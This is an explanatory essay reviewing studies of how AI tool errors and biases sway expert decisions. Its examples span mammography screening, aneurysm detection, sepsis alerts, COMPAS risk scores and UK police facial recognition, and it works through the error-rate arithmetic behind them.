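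In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had the same radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, to avoid comparing different people. The radiologists read them first alone and then with what they believed were three different AI programs. The researchers had written all the supposed AI results themselves, and labelled the X-rays of four patients with lung cancer "normal". Alone, the radiologists failed to order a follow-up scan for these patients 2.7% of the time. With the false "normal" label, that rose to between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the result.

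This finding is more worrying than Alberdi's in one respect, because the radiologists overlooked tumours that they almost always found on their own. But the analysis covers only five radiologists and four cancers, or 20 decisions per session, so the exact percentages are very imprecise. The unaided session always came first, but that probably doesn't explain the increase in misses, since familiarity with the images should have reduced them.

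Neither experiment shows whether readers fail to see the tumour or see it and dismiss it. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British screening programme as they read 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a current commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%.

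Their eye movements changed much less. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that each fixation was slightly shorter, although the researchers' conference abstract attributes the shorter fixations to the false alarms. Changes this small seem unlikely to explain a drop of 32 points. Some readers probably looked at the tumour and took the lack of a prompt as a reason not to recall the woman. Alberdi and colleagues had suspected the same of their own readers. Averages over a whole mammogram can't confirm this, because they don't show whether a reader looked at the tumour.

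The readers in the eye-tracking study also became less likely to recall healthy women in the second round, even those the AI had wrongly flagged. Part of the lost sensitivity may therefore reflect a general reluctance to recall women when the AI was present. Researchers filled all these test sets with AI misses, so the experiments show that experts are susceptible to them but don't measure how many patients are harmed in ordinary practice.

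### Computer-aided detection in practice

CAD's designers meant it to catch what a reader might overlook, not to help judge what the reader had already seen. In an early evaluation, R2 ImageChecker, the program in Alberdi's study, had a sensitivity of about 90% but placed an average of 2.06 marks on each case. At a prevalence of 0.6%, 1,000 women would receive roughly 2,000 marks, but only six of the women would have cancer, so readers had to dismiss nearly every mark. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that a film without marks might therefore be more informative than a film with them, and that readers came to use the software for reassurance, which its designers had not intended.

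In the British trial that preceded their experiment, 50 readers went through 180 cases with and without CAD, and it made no significant difference to the readers' average sensitivity or specificity. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, by Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, reanalysed the problem by type of reader. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), the reanalysis found that CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 points among the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating, who were better than the tool.

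Results from routine US screening were no better. In 2007 Fenton and colleagues linked the use of CAD to lower accuracy, measured by the area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen woman without it. Roy and colleagues report it as 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without. Misses were only part of the problem. *The message matters* cites the same study as evidence that wrong marks led to more recalls.

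Diagnostic Imaging reported at the time that many radiologists rejected the study's design and conclusions, though prominent critics agreed that misuse of CAD was a worry. If misuse was the problem, better habits might have solved it, but Lehman and colleagues found in 2015 that US radiologists reading digital mammograms were still no more accurate with CAD than without it.

### What the newer screening studies found

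A higher detection rate doesn't prove that a screening programme misses less, because some of the extra cancers it finds might never have caused harm. A more direct measure is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due. Some are new, fast-growing tumours that nobody could have seen at the screen, while others were visible but overlooked. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British evaluation of Google's software, the AI detected 25% of the interval cancers, which suggests that these had left some trace on the earlier mammogram.

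MASAI, the Swedish trial introduced earlier, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading. The software set the number of readers and marked suspicious areas. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The AI passed because the researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher.

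Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant gain, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 with AI and 52,872 without, which implies about 82 and 93 interval cancers. The detection rates in Sánchez's review, 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, yet that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers may be tumours that would have surfaced later, in which case early detection could help, or that would never have surfaced. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

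The result is still reassuring. Radiologists did about 44% less reading, and the number of missed cancers did not noticeably rise. The interval cancers were also less often invasive (75 against 89). But the total doesn't show whether some of the 82 women had a tumour that a radiologist would have spotted if the software hadn't scored the scan as low-risk. Extra cancers found in other women could offset such misses in the total.

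The German PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, is larger but less conclusive about misses. It covers 463,094 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of them screened with AI support. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000). These results are valuable because they come from everyday practice, but the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed. Detection rates alone also can't show how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists missed.

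### Why the newer tools did better

Accuracy is part of the answer. CAD missed around 30% of the cancers in the British trial's test sets and marked most of the healthy women's films. In the British evaluation of Google's software, the AI found 54.1% of cancers over 39 months of follow-up, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, with nearly the same specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a CAD mark isn't the same as an AI recommendation to recall, but the difference in false alarms is very large.

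A rough calculation shows why a tool's accuracy matters. Suppose radiologists lose 32 points of sensitivity on every cancer their tool misses, as in the eye-tracking study. If the tool misses a third of cancers, they have to gain 16 points on the cancers it finds to keep their overall sensitivity the same. If it misses a tenth, they need less than 4. The real loss is probably smaller than 32 points and will vary between tools, but for any fixed loss, a tool that misses more cancers requires a larger gain on the ones it finds.

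Better accuracy makes these losses rarer, but it doesn't make experts better at avoiding them when the tool does miss something. The eye-tracking study used a modern tool that, much like CAD, marked scans that a person was reading. Readers did far worse on the cancers the tool missed.

The tool's position in the workflow probably helped too. CAD could improve a decision only if the reader paid attention to its marks, and readers had learned to ignore most of them. In MASAI the software also assigned a second radiologist to the scans with the highest scores, where cancer was most likely. If a cancer had a low score, one radiologist still read the scan, although two would have read it in the trial's comparison group.

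MASAI changed the software and the workflow together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The software's accuracy seems likely to account for more of the improvement, because MASAI's radiologists saw marks on the scans much as radiologists using CAD had. A direct test would give two groups of radiologists the same modern software and compare the rates of interval cancer among their patients. Both groups would see the software's marks, but only one would also have it allocate the second readings.

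## What happens when the AI raises a false alarm?

False alarms can do harm in two opposite ways. An expert may believe one and act on it, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy for a healthy woman or police arrest an innocent man after a false face match. Or an expert who has seen many false alarms may start dismissing the AI's alarms, including real ones.

### Experts who act on the alarm

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with advice that the researchers presented as an AI system's output. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that runs from a normal mammogram to one that very probably shows cancer. The advice was correct for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

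When the AI's advice was right, experience made little difference: inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly, moderately experienced readers 81.3% and very experienced readers 82.3%. When the advice was wrong, the inexperienced readers got only 19.8% right, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the 11 inexperienced readers had read mammograms for an average of five months, and the five very experienced ones for nearly 11 years. The inexperienced readers typically rated the AI's accuracy nine out of ten and their own skill two, so they had good reason to follow its advice.

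The percentages above cover both advice that was too high, which amounts to a false alarm, and advice that was too low. More experienced readers were less biased by advice that was too high. On the researchers' measure of bias, inexperienced readers averaged 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2. The study's abstract gives separate results only for advice that was too high, so we can't tell from it whether readers followed one kind of error more readily than the other.

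The size of the drop is also hard to interpret, because nobody read the mammograms without the AI and the percentages come from two different sets of mammograms. Correct advice may have raised the scores on the first set, and the second set may have been harder. In either case, the wrong advice accounts for less than the full 60-point gap. Sánchez classes simulated reading experiments as hypothesis-generating for reasons like these. Still, the mammograms would have to be very oddly chosen for difficulty alone to explain such a large gap.

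Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, avoided this problem by comparing each radiologist's readings with and without AI. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery wall, on 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once alone and once with commercial software that marks suspected aneurysms. On ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a vessel. The radiologists were grouped by experience, three to a group, so each group made 30 ratings of these false alarms.

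| Radiologists | Rated "certainly not an aneurysm", alone | With AI | Recommended a follow-up MRI, alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

Only the changes among inexperienced readers were statistically significant. The software affected more than borderline judgements. In most of the cases where a reader was more suspicious with the software, that same reader had been certain without it that the vessel was normal.

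The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the tool. They found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the software. About 20 in every 1,000 people have a brain aneurysm. Suppose the software marks all 20 and wrongly marks 100 of the other 980 people. At the inexperienced readers' rates, it would help them find about 6 more aneurysms and lead them to send about 40 more healthy people for an MRI. The extra scans may well be worthwhile, since a burst aneurysm can kill and an MRI is fairly harmless. But many aneurysms never burst, and treating them has its own risks.

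The three very experienced readers finished about a quarter faster with the software and, on balance, followed none of its false alarms. Three readers are weak evidence that experience protects people in general, and Dratsch's very experienced readers still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the advice was wrong. The tasks may explain some of the difference. A neuroradiologist can look at the marked spot and recognise a vessel loop, whereas a BI-RADS category sums up a whole mammogram, which leaves the reader nothing as specific to check.

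Experts can also act on a false alarm without believing it. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy about positive AI findings, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing. This pressure didn't show in the very experienced readers' recommendations, but they faced no risk of being sued by a patient over the test cases. In a clinic, false alarms may therefore lead to more unnecessary scans than the experiment suggests.

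### Experts who stop responding

Readers in both experiments first saw correct output from the tool, whereas hospital staff often see false alarms first. Alert fatigue is a particular worry with software that warns of sepsis, because sepsis is uncommon and the software recalculates each patient's risk throughout the stay.

The original Epic Sepsis Model raised about seven false alerts for every true one in its 2021 external validation, and it also missed most sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, a figure that *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites. Even some of the true alerts were of little use. As *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* explains, the model took into account whether a patient had received antibiotics. Doctors had usually recognised the problem by then, so the alert gave staff no new information. The developer's own evaluation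 still counted these cases as successes. Epic responded to the criticism by pointing to the "robust clinical workflows" around its tools, but frequent false alerts weaken a workflow that relies on staff to sort true alerts from false ones.

Epic has since stopped selling that model, which was the same for every hospital. In 2022 it released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version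 flagged developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

| Health system | Threshold score (0–100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts for each sepsis case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The last two columns look inconsistent because they count different things. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can cross the threshold many times. The third column counts each patient once, regardless of the number of alerts. The fourth counts every score above the threshold, and a score is correct if sepsis began within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar gap for the same software: 14.5% of flagged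 patients developed sepsis, but only about 4% of predictions above the threshold were right, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Nurses and doctors see alerts one at a time, so the lower, per-alert figure is probably closer to what shapes their response.

A hospital can silence repeat alerts for the same patient, say for eight hours. This reduces interruptions, but Wong and colleagues point out that it does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied between sites, from 14 to 37, so a setting that suits one hospital could give another too many alerts or miss most of its cases.

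The new version's results may also be slightly inflated. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt staff to order both, so a false alarm could be recorded as a correct one. The effect is probably small here, since the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably when hospitals switched versions.

These validations measured how many alerts were false. They did not measure how often staff ignored them, so they show that the conditions for alert fatigue exist without showing how much harm it does. A simple formula gives an idea of what is at stake:

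share of real cases that staff act on because of an alert = sensitivity × share of true alerts that staff act on

Suppose a model flags 60% of sepsis cases and staff act on 80% of its true alerts. The alerts then lead to action in 48% of cases. The hospital lowers the threshold so that the model flags 75% of cases, but the extra false alarms make staff more sceptical, and they now act on only 60% of true alerts. The result is 45%. The model finds more cases than before and fewer patients benefit. To break even, staff would have to keep acting on at least 64% of true alerts. (Staff may recognise sepsis in some of the other patients without any help, so these figures don't give the number of missed cases.)

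### Trusting the alarm and trusting the silence

So far, "trust in the tool" has covered two behaviors, which the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer separated. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* is taking no precautions while it is silent. A perfectly rational user's compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, and their reliance on how often nothing is wrong when the alarm is silent. False alarms should therefore weaken only compliance, and misses only reliance. For example, if a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, its silence is still good evidence that the house is not on fire.

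People do not behave quite like this. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key whenever the gauge left a safe range, and these failures occurred in 40 of 80 trials. Some students had no alert. Others had a spoken alert that was perfect, that missed 32 of the 40 failures, or that gave a false alarm in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

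| Type of alert | Skill at telling failures from non-failures (d′) | Response time when a true alarm sounded |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | 3.03 | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.41 s |
| Misses only | 2.61 | 0.37 s |
| False alarms only | 2.04 | 1.69 s |

The students whose alert missed failures still answered its alarms as quickly as those with a perfect alert. Misses weakened their reliance on the alert, as expected, but not their compliance with it. The students who got false alarms still responded to 93% of the true ones, but took about four times as long as students with the perfect alert, probably because they checked the gauge first. In this experiment, alert fatigue mainly delayed responses, and delay can itself be harmful in a condition like sepsis.

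More surprisingly, the false alarms also made the students rely less on the alert when it was silent. This alert never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge during silent periods. But they tracked worse during those periods than students with the perfect alert, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. Overall, they were worse at spotting failures than students with no alert.

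One explanation is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. A person who checks a false alarm learns at once that the alarm was wrong, but may never discover a miss. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested this explanation by making the two errors equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Before each image, they saw a red cue if the system predicted a 3 and a green cue if it did not. After each answer, they learned whether they had been right.

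The asymmetry remained. In two of the groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time. Students used it in the group whose red cue was right 95% of the time, but gave it no detectable weight in the group whose red cue was right only 75% of the time. In the other two groups, the researchers varied the green cue's reliability instead, and this made no difference to how students used the red one. So visibility can't be the whole explanation, at least in its simplest form. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them check for themselves when the tool reports nothing.

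That explanation would also fit a study by Gérard and Manzey (2010), which Wiczorek and colleagues cite. In that study, a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the positive predictive value. By that measure, a single miss damages trust more than a single false alarm does.

### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms are worse than misses. Their experiment supports this for a system that makes equal numbers of each error, in a task where half the trials contain a real failure. But it measured how repeated errors change people's use of a tool, not whether a particular false alarm misleads people more easily than a particular miss.

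Vicente and Matute (2026) tested that directly in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants classified pictures of 60 invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy, and a simulated AI gave a recommendation on each one. The AI was wrong about ten samples, all of the same type. Participants were randomly assigned either an AI that made these errors by calling healthy samples diseased or one that made them by calling diseased samples healthy.

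In the first experiment, with 175 students, people made more mistakes when the AI's errors were false positives than when they were false negatives. The researchers hadn't expected this, and the two groups had also followed different instructions about which colour of cell indicated disease. So they swapped which instructions went with which type of error in two further experiments, with 198 and 243 participants recruited online. Neither showed a significant difference between the error types (p = 0.269 and p = 0.060).

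These results don't show that the two errors are equally misleading. People still tended to make more mistakes after false positives, and the last result only just missed the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the second experiment, participants who had not been warned about AI errors misclassified 35% of the affected samples when the AI gave false positives and 24% when it gave false negatives. Studies of this size could easily miss a modest difference. The participants were also laypeople with nothing at stake, and Vicente and Matute suggest that they may have given the two errors equal weight, whereas doctors would not.

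In the eye-tracking study of British screening staff who read mammograms, however, the AI's misses sharply lowered the readers' sensitivity, as AuntMinnie reported, while its false alarms did not make them recall more healthy women. False alarms strongly influenced the inexperienced radiologists in Kim's study, but that study included no comparable set of misses. Which error misleads people more seems to depend on the task and who is doing it, and no experiment here supports a general ranking.

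The total harm also depends on how many errors of each kind there are and how much harm each one does. The screening clinic described earlier had 497 false alarms and only 6 misses among 10,000 people. Suppose its radiologists needlessly recall one in ten of the people the tool wrongly flags, or about 50 people. If the tool's failure to flag a case lowers their chance of spotting it by 32 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking study, they overlook about two more cases than they would have alone. Most people would probably consider the two overlooked cases worse, even though the false alarms affected far more patients. Kim's radiologists likewise agreed overwhelmingly that high sensitivity mattered far more than specificity.

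But alert fatigue connects the two errors, which this comparison treats as separate. If the clinic's radiologists become so used to false alarms that they dismiss one in ten of the tool's 54 correct flags, they will miss about five real cases, unless they would have acted on those cases without the tool. That is nearly as many as the tool itself misses.

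## What happens when the errors fall more heavily on some groups?

An AI tool's errors rarely fall evenly across groups. When errors are uneven, people can disagree about whether the tool is biased, because it can treat two groups equally by one measure and very unequally by another. Even when the bias is obvious in the overall statistics, an expert who sees one case at a time may not notice it.

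### Equally reliable, unequally wrong

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the program was unbiased. Among defendants COMPAS rated as higher risk, about 60% of both black and white defendants were arrested again.

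Both sides had their figures right. ProPublica was comparing *false positive rates*, the share of non-cases that a tool flags (1 minus its specificity). Northpointe was comparing positive predictive values (PPV). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two are related:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the prevalence, and the *false negative rate* is the share of cases that the tool misses. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − false negative rate) of the population, and it makes (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the population that is wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share of people who are not cases, gives the false positive rate.

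So if two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but a different prevalence, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 defendants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of rearrest | 50% | 30% |
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Rearrested and flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 233 | 140 |
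| Flags that are right (PPV) | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

A judge who looks back at the flagged defendants will find that the tool was right 60% of the time in both groups. But a person in Group A who would never have been arrested again is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a similar person in Group B. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score could look unbiased to the person passing sentence but biased to the defendant.

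Equalising the false positive rates would not make a flag equally reliable in both groups. If both groups had a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%, the PPV would be 78% in Group A and 60% in Group B. Equal error rates would produce equal PPVs only if the tool's flags were never wrong or the two groups had the same prevalence.

In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. Through the p ÷ (1 − p) term, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, and most of the remainder comes from the false negative rates, which were about 28% for black defendants and 48% for white defendants in the published counts. COMPAS therefore erred towards severity for black defendants and towards leniency for white defendants.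 ProPublica had counted scores above 4 out of 10 as higher risk. Some critics thought that cut-off too low, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained with a cut-off of 7.

The disparity may not be only arithmetic. ProPublica also found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after it controlled for later offending, criminal history, age and gender. The calculations also use the prevalence of *arrest*, not of offending. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the data exaggerate the difference in offending, and a tool can match those data perfectly but still misjudge how likely people are to reoffend.

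The effect on defendants depends on what judges do with the scores. Chouldechova analysed the simplest policy, in which everyone rated high-risk gets a heavier penalty and everyone else a lighter one. If the difference is a year in prison, black defendants who would not have been arrested again serve an average of 5.4 extra months, and white defendants in the same position serve 2.8. Real judges don't follow scores this mechanically, and they can widen or narrow the gap if they override scores more often for one race than another.

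### Clinicians with a biased tool

People can reasonably disagree about what a fair tool would look like in the COMPAS dispute. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) deliberately built biased tools to find out what experts do when a tool is plainly biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

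The Hospitalist reported that each clinician worked through nine cases: two alone, six with an AI model's predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Some of the AI predictions came from a reasonably accurate model. Others came from models that the researchers had trained to take a shortcut, such as predicting a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

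| | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | about −9 points |

The heatmaps contained clues that the models were biased. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted features such as low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. But the 2.3 percentage points of accuracy that the heatmaps recovered were not statistically significant, according to Healthcare Dive. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to tell them. A coloured patch on an X-ray leaves clinicians to work out much of that themselves.

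The biased advice lowered accuracy nearly four times as much as the good advice raised it. If these effects carried over to a hospital, a tool that gave biased advice in one case in five would not improve accuracy overall. A rarer bias would be harder to spot. Suppose the tool is biased only for patients over 80, who make up a tenth of admissions, and helps everyone else as much as the standard model did. Average accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points, and the hospital would probably call the tool a success, even though accuracy for patients over 80 would fall by 11 points.

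That calculation assumes that clinicians would follow the tool's advice about older patients as readily as they did in the experiment. They might learn to distrust it after seeing how those patients fared, but as with sepsis alerts, it is hard to notice a pattern one patient at a time. The study also used written cases, so the clinicians could not examine a patient or order another test when the advice looked odd.

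### People who keep the bias after the tool has gone

A hospital that discovers such a bias can switch the tool off. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether that is enough to end the bias's effect on decisions. It used the same tissue-sample task as the pair's later work on false positives and false negatives. The right answer depended on whether a sample had more dark or light cells, and the simulated AI was always wrong about samples with 40% dark cells and right about the rest.

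The task was easy. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those working alone misclassified an average of 0.69 of the ten affected samples, while those with the AI misclassified 2.21. In two further experiments, with 199 and 197 participants recruited online, Vicente and Matute removed the AI partway through for some and introduced it partway through for others.

| | Affected samples misclassified in first phase | In second phase |
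|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

Removing the AI halved the errors in one experiment and barely reduced them in the other. In both, people who had used the AI kept making its characteristic mistake without it. Practising alone beforehand didn't protect people. In Experiment 3, the group that started alone showed that it could do the task, but did as badly as everyone else once the AI was introduced. In that experiment, 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, so blind faith wasn't the problem.

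Vicente and Matute suggest two explanations. People may need time to start paying attention again after relying on the AI, or they may have learned a new rule from its advice. The results for ambiguous samples, which were half dark and half light, favour the second explanation. The AI had never given advice on these samples, yet people who had used it put more of them in the category that it had wrongly assigned to the 40% samples (3.72 out of 5, against 2.65 for people who had worked alone first). Inattention should have made their answers more random, so a shift in one direction suggests instead that they had moved the boundary between the two categories.

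It is less clear that the same would happen to a doctor. The participants had learned the rule minutes earlier and never found out which answers were right, so it was natural for them to learn from the AI's labels. A radiologist has years of training that work against this. However, Vicente and Matute's 2026 paper cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues, who reported that a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions, apparently because they had intuitively worked out its criteria. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also found that people became more biased after repeated contact with a biased AI, across several tasks and types of algorithm. The tendency looks real, but it is unknown how long it lasts in an experienced professional who gets feedback.

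### Police face recognition in Britain

Police face recognition is an unusually well-documented case of a biased tool in everyday use. When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, such as one from a security camera or doorbell, they can compare it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns a list of the most similar faces. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

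The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), published that December, reports an independent test of the software commissioned by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers from each ethnic group and sex. It ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not.

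For the searches with no right answer, the laboratory reported the *false positive identification rate*, which is the share of such searches that return at least one face scoring above the threshold. At a rate of 5%, the police get at least one name in one of every twenty searches for somebody who isn't in the database, and any name they get is wrong. This does not mean that 5% of matches are wrong, or that an innocent person has a 5% chance of coming up.

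The threshold has an enormous effect on this rate:

| Threshold | Right person found, if in the database | False positives: White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

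These gaps arise because the software is worse at telling some people's faces apart. Differences in prevalence can't explain them, though they partly explain the gaps in COMPAS. The laboratory measured the rate only in searches for people who were not in the database, so how often each group's suspects are in the database doesn't affect the rate.

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black subjects was more than 100 times the rate for white subjects. That ratio is very imprecise because the white figure probably rests on a single search, but the difference between the groups is far too large to be chance. At 0.70, the ratio is only about four, but the gap is 39 percentage points, compared with 5 at 0.80. Any single ratio quoted for this software therefore depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

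Looking at race alone is also misleading. At 0.80, the rate for Black men was 0.4%, so nearly all of the excess among Black subjects came from women. Asian men had a higher rate than Asian women, 5.3% against 3.0%, though that difference could be chance. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false positives, but the software then misses Black suspects most often. It finds 98% of the Asian people who are in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. A threshold of 0.85, between the other two, looks much better than either. The software then finds about 97% of both Black and white people, and the differences in false positives are too small to be statistically significant. Police could not just copy that number, however. The test pictures were mostly sharp and well lit,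 and blurred footage produces different scores. A database 100 times larger also gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike.

A false match harms the person in the database whose face is returned, who is usually but not always of the same sex and ethnicity as the suspect in the picture that police submit. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly matched if suspects had the same mix of sexes and ethnicities as the people whom police arrest. With a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of the wrong top matches, though they account for only 7% of arrests. Black women would make up 9%, against 1% of arrests. White men would still be the largest group, at 29%, because they account for more than two-thirds of arrests.

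### Why police resisted a higher threshold

Police leaders knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%, and an internal document described the results as "of limited benefit".

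The harm done by such a large fall depends on how many of the lost leads were correct. The higher threshold may have worked as 0.90 did in the laboratory, where it kept about 92% of correct matches and no false ones. In that case, about 15% of searches had been finding the right person before the change, and another 41% had been producing only wrong names. Or the real pictures may have been so poor that the higher threshold threw out a great many correct matches, in which case the forces had reason to object. The number of leads alone doesn't show which happened, so somebody would have to check the lost ones.

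The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold is in use. But the Home Office says that, at that threshold, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the disparities were large.

In its reply to the findings, the Home Office acknowledged that the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It argued that people would catch the errors, because a trained operator looks at every possible match and an investigating officer reviews it. Both have to look for other evidence, since a match counts as intelligence, not proof. The police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office had bought a new algorithm that could run without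 significant differences between groups, and planned to test it in operation in early 2026. It asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter and kept the old software running in the meantime.

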